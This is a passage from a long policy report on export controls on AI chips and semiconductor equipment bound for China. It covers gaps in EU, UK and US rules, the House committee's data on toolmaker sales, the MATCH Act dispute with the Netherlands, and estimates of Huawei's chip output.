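| EUV | Scanners, masks and pellicles | More equipment for EUV lithography, and equipment for developing and inspecting masks |
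| Cleaning | No separate entry for cleaning tools | Tools that clean one wafer at a time |

The exact thresholds and new paragraph numbers are not confirmed, so it is unclear which chips the new item covers. Its phrase "one or more digital processing units" also appears in the 2025 entry, so the wording doesn't show what changed. The new item could cover chips with a lower TPP, perhaps combined with a density test like the American one, in which case the A100 and L40S might now need an EU licence. It could also cover a narrower group of chips that the 2025 formula missed. The EU column in the chip table above is therefore certain to apply only until 19 November 2026.

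It is clearer which way the tool controls are changing. The EU's 2025 tool entries covered neither cleaning nor mask inspection. Molybdenum is another metal used for very narrow connections, and also in memory chips. The Dutch entries of April 2025 for similar tools may indicate what the EU now covers.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade laid Britain's update, the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026, before Parliament on 3 November. The department's notice gives no entry numbers or thresholds, but the subjects it lists match the EU's, so the British entries are probably similar. The regulations were due to take effect on 1 December, but whether they did is unconfirmed.

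The British regulations also abolish an authorisation inherited from the EU that let exporters ship many listed items to certain countries without a separate application. Companies already registered to use it have until 1 April 2027 to switch to a British open licence.

On 5 November 2026, Finland's government proposed a law to remove overlaps between its earlier controls and the EU regulation, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Export Control News* (2026). The chip entry 3A901.c is an obvious candidate for removal, since the EU entry covers the H100 and B300 without the transfer-rate condition. But the Finnish entry also covers analogue processors, so if Parliament deletes it entirely, Finland will lose its control on them unless the EU's 2026 additions include one.

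## What still falls outside the new entries?

Chinese chipmakers can still buy many foreign tools that help make AI chips, often because they say the tools are for making older kinds of chips. Most control lists also don't cover general-purpose components, repairs to machines already in China, or chips just below a speed threshold. Only the United States is known to list high-bandwidth memory. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not import, but a new US rule now restricts large-scale rentals of this kind. Smuggling is a different problem because it breaks existing rules.

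### Tools that depend on the buyer's stated use

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, counts more than three dozen kinds of chipmaking tool that require a US licence for any buyer in China, because only factories for advanced chips need them. Other tools are "node-agnostic", meaning that factories need them for both old and new chips. Entries 3B993 and 3B994 contain many of these, including ion implanters, cleaning tools, and ASML's 1970i and 1980i scanners. US rules restrict them only if they go to a factory that makes advanced chips or to a company on a restricted list.

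For processors, "advanced" means the 16/14 nm generation or newer. A Chinese factory that says it makes 28 nm chips is therefore outside the restriction, although the 1980i is useful for making both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The factory can change its plans after delivery or pass the machine to another company.

The Dutch entry of September 2024 closed part of this gap because it covers the 1970i and 1980i regardless of the buyer. But Dutch officials still have to judge each application largely by what the buyer tells them, and the entry does not cover immersion scanners with an overlay above 2.40 nm.

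The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero after the Dutch listed them. Buyers evidently moved to the best model still available. China's share of ASML's sales, by number of machines, rose quickly:

| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
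| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By revenue, China's share in 2024 was only 36%, because ASML sells its most expensive machines, the EUV models, elsewhere.

### What the five largest toolmakers sold

The House committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The five companies together have 80–85% of the world market. The data cover the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and the committee relied on the companies for the accuracy of the data.

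In 2024, five chipmaking equipment suppliers earned $38 billion in China, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their worldwide revenue. TrendForce (2025) puts China's share of revenue at 44% for Tokyo Electron, 42% for Lam, 41% for KLA, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials. Because the $38 billion includes services, tools for making older types of chips, and apparently sales to foreign-owned factories in China, it is a better measure of China's dependence on these suppliers than of gaps in the controls.

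The House Select Committee on the CCP uses the term "restricted entities" for Chinese companies on any of three US government lists. In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Since 2022, the American companies' sales to such customers had fallen by 56%, while the two foreign companies' combined sales had more than tripled. A footnote gives a different trend for the American companies, apparently because two measures were mixed up. American companies need a licence for most such sales, whereas Dutch and Japanese companies usually need one only if their own governments require it.

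The difference almost disappears if one also counts sales to companies that the United States restricted later, up to February 2025. On that measure, restricted customers accounted for 20% of Lam and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024, and 19% of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. The United States listed them only in December 2024.

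Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its revenue from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that newer firms had replaced the restricted ones as buyers. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, since the newer firms may simply have been equipping their own new factories. Either way, officials were listing companies after the equipment had arrived.

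Listing a company did not always stop sales either. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, but set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. That presumption did not cover node-agnostic tools, which can also make older chips. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110 and refused 22; the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced tools, though it did not see what they were.

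Each toolmaker told the House Select Committee on the CCP that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not look for violations and does not allege any. Some toolmakers also said their business in China grew because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, so they filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This is plausible, and China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 24% in early 2025. But a backlog does not explain why new orders for the 1980i nearly tripled in 2024.

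ASML also said that its best immersion scanners could make 3–5 nm chips only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the share of working chips would "likely be economically unjustifiable". That is a reason to control the other equipment too, but it has little bearing on 7 nm chips, which Chinese factories already sell.

### How much could the older scanners produce?

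The American Enterprise Institute tried to estimate this in its April 2026 study of lithography. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. If 70% went to China, Chinese buyers received about 90, worth $5–7 billion. A machine of this class can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, so its theoretical limit is

275 × 24 × 365 = 2.4 million exposures a year

The Institute concludes that the 90 machines could support several million wafers of 7 nm chips, after allowing for the repeated exposures that multiple patterning needs. It compares this with Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million AI processor dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026. It also says that China has several hundred immersion machines in total.

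The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines never stop and that factories use all of them for 7 nm chips, when many certainly make chips for cars, phones and appliances. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high. A wafer holds several dozen large AI processors, so even if only ten on each wafer worked, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers.

China therefore probably has enough scanners to meet Huawei's 2026 target, and something else probably limits production, such as memory or the share of chips that work. A ban on new scanners would restrict later growth more than current output.

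The Institute makes three recommendations, of which two concern new sales:

- **Rules based on what a tool can produce.** Congress should have the Commerce Department define lithography machines by measurable properties, such as lens aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion, whatever the buyer says about their use.
- **A countrywide presumption of denial.** Officials should start from refusal for every buyer in China, so that an unlisted company cannot buy for a listed one.
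- **Limits on servicing.** The United States should work with allies to stop ASML and others from maintaining machines in China that can make near-frontier chips.

The Dutch entries already define scanners by such properties, so the first proposal would mainly change American rules and bring in older models. One of the Institute's examples, the 28 nm machine that SMIC has been testing, does not support the proposal because the machine is Chinese-made and no export control would have kept it from SMIC. The second proposal has a stronger case because the committee's figures show how easily purchases can move between companies.

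For both, the American Enterprise Institute would first seek a binding public agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. If that failed, the United States could claim jurisdiction on the basis of American parts, such as the light sources that ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes. The Institute acknowledges that its proposals would cost ASML revenue, cause friction with the Dutch government and probably provoke Chinese retaliation, but considers continued stockpiling worse.

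The House Select Committee on the CCP would go much further and require a licence for every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the largest size, which factories use for most chips at about 90 nm and below. This rule would be harder to avoid than an overlay threshold, which a toolmaker can miss by redesigning its product, because the toolmaker would struggle to sell a modern factory a tool for smaller wafers. But the simpler rule would also cover equipment for ordinary car and appliance chips. The committee would allow licences where a Chinese company makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool, which resembles the foreign availability test that ended controls on etching tools in 2015.

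### Components for Chinese toolmakers

The EU's tool entry, 3B501, covers "specially designed components" of the tools it lists. It does not cover general-purpose pumps, valves and power supplies, or parts for unlisted tools. The American catch-all for Chinese toolmaking covers only parts on the US list. A Chinese toolmaker can therefore buy many ordinary foreign parts, unless the company is on the Entity List or another control applies.

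These parts matter because toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Even ASML depends on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT for its lenses and mirrors. ASML told investors that without them it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Chinese lithography companies have no optics of that quality.

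The committee wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to ask the industry which components are critical, let companies answer confidentially, and update the resulting list every year. Officials probably need that help, since a scanner's supply chain is a commercial secret. But the companies that know most about a component are usually those that would lose sales if the Bureau listed it.

The American Enterprise Institute considers components less urgent. It worries that a Chinese factory might buy the parts of a banned scanner in several countries and assemble them, but judges this much harder than buying the complete machine. This reasoning is convincing for copies of ASML's scanners, but it does not apply to the committee's concern about Chinese toolmakers, which have their own designs and may need only one or two foreign parts to make them work.

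### Servicing machines already in China

A list entry applies when an item crosses a border, so it does not apply to a scanner already in Shanghai. Specially designed spare parts for a listed scanner do need a licence, but some repairs, such as realigning a lens, involve no new item. The EU's know-how entry, 3E001, covers how to develop or produce listed equipment but not how to repair it. EU law controls technical assistance mainly when it is connected with weapons or a military use, as with the catch-all.

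The House Select Committee on the CCP found that no ally had matched the American requirement for a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese factories. ASML, which has a repair centre in Beijing, asked the US government in 2023 and 2024 for licences that named SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries as recipients. None of the applications the committee examined had been approved. ASML could still send most items from the Netherlands without US permission.

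The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. The institute's third recommendation would end this servicing for every machine above a capability threshold, whoever owns it. Only this recommendation of the three would affect scanners China already has, so it would probably reduce current production the most. It is uncertain how quickly production would fall, because Chinese engineers have experience upgrading these machines and could probably keep some running, perhaps by taking parts from others.

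The House committee proposes restricting servicing through an existing US rule, which forbids anyone to service an item they know is connected with an export violation. It wants the Bureau to declare that advanced Chinese factories have likely obtained some equipment illegally, so that even foreign engineers would need a US licence to work there. General suspicion about a group of factories seems a weak basis for that requirement, and the Dutch government would probably contest it. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing through new legislation instead.

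Cutting off maintenance would also affect factories that make only ordinary chips, because they use the same scanners. The committee suggests that existing factories that make older chips might keep their servicing if officials see no major security risk. That would protect the supply of car chips, but the rule would again depend on what factory operators say they produce.

### High-bandwidth memory

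The EU's AI chip entry requires a chip to have at least one digital processing unit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) only stores data, so the entry does not cover it, however fast it is. Its makers sell it for use at ordinary temperatures, so the Wassenaar entries for heat-resistant and radiation-hardened memory do not cover it either. The EU added more integrated circuits in November 2026, but it is not confirmed whether these include memory.

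American rules also apply to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea, so the gap in other lists has limited effect for now. But a European or Korean customs officer who finds a shipment of HBM bound for China may have only an American rule to go by. Even the US entry does not cover the HBM in Nvidia's H20, because it is already packaged with a processor.

China can also try to make the memory itself, which again depends on access to chipmaking tools. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (the kind of memory in HBM), plans to produce HBM in volume. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers, although it is on a US Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. A sister company was on none of the three US lists and bought from all five.

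### Chips below the threshold

The controls apply to AI chips based on the performance of each chip, not the combined performance of a shipment. Exporting a single H100 from the EU requires a licence. Under the EU's 2025 text, a shipment of 50,000 A100s did not require one, even though their combined peak speed equals that of about 16,000 H100s.

Many slower chips are an imperfect substitute for fewer fast ones. They require more electricity, buildings and connections, and the extra traffic between chips slows training. Running a finished model is affected less, since each server can answer its own users. A threshold for single chips therefore restricts the training of the largest models more effectively than their use.

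Lowering the threshold would cover the A100, but also more gaming cards and workstation chips. Designers could then design chips to stay just under the new limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 under an earlier one. Officials can also restrict a single chip by letter, as they did with the H20, but a letter binds only the company that receives it.

Officials could instead count the total computing power a buyer acquires. The Biden administration's worldwide rule would have done this for whole countries. To do it for individual buyers, officials would need a record of past purchases, and a buyer could still hide its total by splitting orders among several companies. Counting is easier at a data centre, where the chips are in one place.

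### Computing power rented from abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results, while the chips stay in Malaysia. A control list covers goods, software and technology, and the operator transfers none of these to the company. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

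A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a US licence to buy advanced chips since 17 November 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without a licence.

The US rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a press release from BIS (2026), which issued the rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send listed AI chips or servers anywhere abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

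Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s

or about 220 B300s. The 2,048 H800s behind DeepSeek's V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a Chinese company that wanted to rent such a cluster abroad would exceed the limit almost three times over.

The rule makes several demands on data centres that serve Chinese companies:

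- They must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.
- They must add up computing power across "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network as one system.
- They need a licence if they later begin to provide more than the limit, even if they bought the chips for another purpose.
- If they already provided more than the limit before the rule appeared, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

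Chinese companies can still rent chips in smaller amounts. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running finished ones. The rule also doesn't cover chips below the American thresholds or HBM sold separately. It appears not to affect data centres in the United States, because supplying them involves no export.

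The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for an online shop or posts for a social network. These systems run on the same chips as other AI models, so an operator has to know what its customer is using the chips for. Like the rules on older scanners, the exemption therefore depends on a use that the customer declares and could change.

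It is also unclear how the new rule treats older contracts. In May 2026 the Bureau told "bona fide" data centre operators that its guidance on Chinese-owned companies did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the Bureau did not define "bona fide". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

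## What would the MATCH Act change, and why do allies oppose it?

The MATCH Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to stop selling certain chipmaking tools to China. The versions introduced in April 2026 set the deadline at 150 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to that ally's tools. The Dutch government and the European Commission insist on making decisions about export controls themselves. On 8 December 2026, a softened version was included in the text of the annual US defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

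### Which tools and factories the bill covers

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Act in the House on 2 April with ten cosponsors, five from each party. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a Senate version on 13 April with one other Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader.

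The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text of 2 April, covers a chipmaking tool or component if no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Some tools count automatically:

- all immersion DUV scanners, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics"
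- tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the layers of high-bandwidth memory
- cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures and suit the deep holes in memory chips
- cobalt deposition tools

The cobalt item has no performance limit, so it would restore the control that the Bureau of Industry and Security had dropped for older tools. The bill also presumes that everything in the US entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 is covered. Those entries include many node-agnostic tools, which US rules now restrict only for certain buyers.

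Officials would have to refuse every licence to ship these tools to China, whatever the buyer planned to make with them. Existing factories that foreign companies still own, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt.

The bill would apply stricter rules to "covered facilities", which include advanced chip factories in China, any factory of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and any factory of a Chinese toolmaker. Suppliers could not ship them anything over which the United States can claim jurisdiction, and the bill extends that jurisdiction to foreign goods containing even one chip presumably made with American technology. The ban would probably apply to a German vacuum pump with an electronic controller, for example. Chinese toolmakers would therefore lose access to many of the ordinary foreign parts that no list entry covers.

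Part of this definition seems too wide even for the bill's purpose. It includes companies that have a joint research agreement with one of the named firms, even if their factories are outside China. Read literally, it could bar exports to a European chipmaker that does joint research with Hua Hong.

Servicing a machine in a covered facility would also require a licence, which officials would refuse. Under the bill, servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates and training, whether done remotely or on site. Control list entries cannot cover much of this work.

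### One scanner, before and after day 150

Suppose Congress has just enacted the House text of 2 April, and a Chinese company that makes 28 nm chips for cars orders an NXT:1980i from ASML. The company is not on any US restricted list.

During the first 150 days, ASML can deliver and install the scanner if the Dutch government grants a licence under the September 2024 entry. ASML doesn't need an American licence, because the buyer does not make advanced chips and the United States currently exempts tools shipped from the Netherlands. Meanwhile, US officials must send Congress a list of covered tools and factories by day 60 and report on their talks with allies by day 90.

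By day 150, one of three things has happened:

- **The Netherlands has adopted a policy of refusing such sales.** Dutch officials turn down the application, and the United States leaves the matter to them.
- **The Netherlands has not adopted one.** US officials name it to Congress and must issue regulations that claim jurisdiction over the scanner. ASML then needs an American licence as well, and the American policy is to refuse.
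- **The Netherlands is taking concrete steps towards one.** US officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

In the first two cases the Chinese company does not get its scanner, and the only difference is which government refuses. The bill sets no separate date for the new US regulations, so a few machines might still leave the Netherlands shortly after day 150.

The company could try to get its scanner early. If ASML delivered it on day 100, the delivery to China would be legal, but the bill's countrywide controls also cover servicing. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, so the first visit would fall around day 280. By then ASML would need a licence to service the machine, and officials would have to refuse it.

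The United States would base its claim to jurisdiction on American parts, such as the light source from Cymer in California, and the bill would lower the share of American content required to anything above zero. The bill would also let officials act indirectly, by restricting what buyers may do with such parts. That could be easier to enforce, because inspectors would deal with a factory in San Diego rather than one in Veldhoven.

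### How the versions differ

In committee, Baumgartner offered a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The table compares it with the original House text and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| Provision | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, late April |
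|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for covered tools | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence, with refusal | Licence, with refusal | Licence |
| Immersion scanners | All | All | Probably all |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | The same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restrict them |
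| Assessment of allies | All together | Country by country | All together |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Unlike a policy of refusal, a presumption of denial allows exceptional approvals. The substitute is ambiguous about servicing. It requires only a licence for servicing, but officials would also have to certify each year that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

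The Senate text has the most precise test of foreign availability. A Chinese tool counts as an alternative only if toolmakers in China and the other listed countries can meet 75% of those countries' demand. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere must also be willing to use the tool instead of the market leader's product. This test is much stricter than the one that ended controls on etching tools in 2015.

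The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Sen. Banks's office (2026) reported that by mid-July the Senate's draft defence bill included the act and two measures on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this greatly improved the act's chances of passing. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three measures.

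For a few days it was uncertain whether the MATCH Act would stay in the defence bill. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the act too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Later on 8 December, the day that report was published, a senior House Republican released the defence bill with the act in it. The House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

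Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that lawmakers had softened the original bill. The softened version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. It is not confirmed whether the final wording would give allies 150 days, 240 days or some other period.

The defence bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, to China for 18 months. These chips are already too fast to qualify for the case-by-case review that the H200 receives, so the ban would mainly stop the government from relaxing its policy during that time. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If that requirement covers the rental itself, it would go further than the November rule, which controls the hardware sent to the data centre.

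### The argument for a deadline

Supporters of the bill argue that the present rules affect American and allied toolmakers unevenly. According to House Select Committee figures, American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American deposition tool may be able to buy a Japanese one. The American company then loses the order, and China still gets the equipment. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill as closing this "allied gap". American Compass, a conservative think tank, told congressional leaders that China was exploiting the gaps.

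They also argue that negotiation is too slow. The Netherlands did not list the 1980i until almost two years after the first American rules, and by 2025 no ally had matched the American restrictions on servicing.

The Dutch government listed the 1980i machine eleven months after Washington claimed control over some sales of it, which suggests that pressure can work. The MATCH Act uses the same incentive by letting US officials withdraw their controls from an ally that adopts matching ones.

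But the Netherlands gained more from that earlier bargain than it would from this one. Listing the 1980i let it decide whether to approve each sale. Under the MATCH Act, an ally would in practice have to refuse sales to keep US controls from applying. The substitute directs US officials to restore their controls if an ally weakens its own through "licensing administration policies or practices". An ally that kept the right equipment on its list but approved too many sales could therefore lose control of those decisions again.

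American policy on chips also weakens the request. Dutch officials can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales that might help China make AI processors when Washington lets Nvidia sell finished H200s there. Many of the bill's supporters in Congress are consistent on this, since they also want tighter limits on Nvidia, but allies have to deal with the policy the government follows now.

### The Dutch and European objections

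Dutch law already requires a licence for ASML's main immersion scanners, so the dispute is mainly about who decides on licence applications. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, lobbied in Washington in June, a visit that NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes as the second by Dutch ministers in a short period. The government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He returned to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

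Complying within 150 days would be difficult even for a willing government. Dutch officials judge each application by its buyer and use, so refusing every application for one country would be a new kind of policy and might face a challenge in court. The EU is also slow to update its common list. In 2025, the new list applied 176 days after the member states stated their commitments, even though they had already agreed by then. The 240 days in the substitute are more realistic.

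The bill would also cost ASML a lot of money. Chinese customers accounted for €9.52 billion of its sales in 2025, or 29.1% of the total, and the company expects a share of about 20% in 2026, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026). An October estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is most of what ASML sold in China in 2025, so it is best read as an upper limit. ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories, and could probably sell dry lithography machines to ordinary Chinese ones.

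A servicing ban could also cost ASML revenue. The company earned €8.19 billion worldwide from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. That figure does not show China's share separately, but it must be substantial, since China has several hundred of ASML's immersion machines. Unlike a lost sale, a servicing ban would also break commitments to customers who bought their machines legally.

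Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said after the meeting that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own interest, because Zeiss makes ASML's optics and Trumpf makes its lasers. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt chip supply chains.

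Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. France's trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available, as Chen reports, but added that France would not react impulsively. Those instruments probably include the 2023 anti-coercion regulation, which allows trade restrictions against a country that tries to force a policy on a member state, though using it against the United States would be drastic.

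Šefčovič also said Europe's existing controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). That may be close to the truth if leakage means illegal exports, as the House committee did not allege violations by ASML. But it does not address the main complaint of the bill's supporters, which is about legal sales, either of models below the threshold or under an approved licence.

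A more serious European argument is that the United States would risk losing cooperation it cannot easily replace. Dutch customs officers can stop a crate at Schiphol, and Dutch officials can examine ASML's records and question its staff. American officials can penalise ASML afterwards or cut off its supply of parts, but they depend on the Dutch government for much of what they know about a shipment. If matching American controls no longer gives a government the right to decide for itself, it has less reason to adopt the next control list entry the United States requests.

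There is little sign yet that the Netherlands would abandon its export controls, which it has justified by its own security. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on 25 November, and the two countries stressed in a joint declaration the importance of consulting each other on export controls. The declaration was a diplomatic gesture and did not change any control list entry. American pressure is more likely to slow work on future lists, since even a friendly Dutch government would find it hard to propose new controls while its parliament was debating that pressure.

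### American toolmakers and China

American toolmakers have reasons both to support and to fear the bill. They have complained about uneven rules at least since SEMI argued against the etching control, and the MATCH Act would remove that kind of disadvantage by restricting their foreign competitors.

The bill would also tighten restrictions on the American companies, because the countrywide ban would cover many of the tools they can still sell to ordinary Chinese factories. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned web guide to the bill, estimates that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had about $19 billion of Chinese revenue at risk in 2025. This appears to be nearly all their Chinese revenue, so the actual loss would be smaller.

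The worst result for these companies would be a ban on their sales that allies did not match. The April substitute has two clauses meant to prevent this. One bars officials from using the deadline extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other states that the bill does not direct officials to adopt controls that have no practical equivalent in allied countries. Neither clause is in the original House text, which suggests that somebody raised the concern during those weeks. It is not confirmed whether the toolmakers did so or whether they support the current bill.

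In July, when senators added the chip measures to their defence bill, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The state-run Global Times has since emphasised the cost to allies. Ma Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Chen that companies would face uncertainty if one country's law allowed a sale that another's forbade, and would reconsider orders, investment and after-sales service.

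Ma's point about conflicting laws is sound, even though China has an obvious interest in dividing the United States from its allies. ASML could hold a valid Dutch licence and still break American rules by delivering a machine. It would probably follow the American rules because it depends on American parts, but that dependence also gives foreign toolmakers a reason to look for other suppliers. They could not quickly replace a component like Cymer's light source, and a fully independent design would be even harder because the rule would cover any machine containing a qualifying chip.

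### Negotiation with and without a threat

The alternative is to negotiate matching controls without a fixed penalty, in line with Chen and Tozzi's call in July for the United States to rally its partners. The MATCH Act has the same aim and also begins with talks. The Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable path, but it provides no such incentives and only calls for officials to assess them.

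A deadline would strengthen American negotiators' position and give allies a reason not to delay, but it would also make a compromise harder for allied governments to defend at home. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill, so they would appear to have given in if they tightened Dutch policy just before the deadline. Without a deadline, they could present the same restrictions as a Dutch decision, as the government did with the 1980i.

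An agreement could also be narrower than the bill. The Netherlands might agree to refuse exports to factories that make AI processors, or to limit servicing there, and keep its discretion over plants that make car chips. Šefčovič has offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", which leaves room for such a deal. But China can keep buying scanners during the talks, and each one delivered will probably be in use for decades.

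## Has listing chips and tools slowed China?

Export controls have probably slowed China's production of AI chips a great deal, mainly by limiting its access to EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The effect on Chinese AI models is smaller and harder to measure, because their developers have also used Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules changed, rented abroad or obtained illegally. The controls have cost foreign suppliers sales and probably helped their Chinese rivals, though China was subsidising those rivals long before 2022.

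### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch based its 2026 Huawei estimate on how many processors Huawei could equip from each source of memory, since memory is the scarcest input.

| Source of memory | Ascend processors in 2026 |
|---|---|
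| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the processors therefore depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

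Chip counts overstate Huawei's position, because its newest processor, the Ascend 950, is only about half as fast at 8 bits as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch therefore converts each company's output into the equivalent number of H100s. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so the national total would be about 1.1 million H100s, less than 5% of Nvidia's output. The American Enterprise Institute puts China even lower, at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

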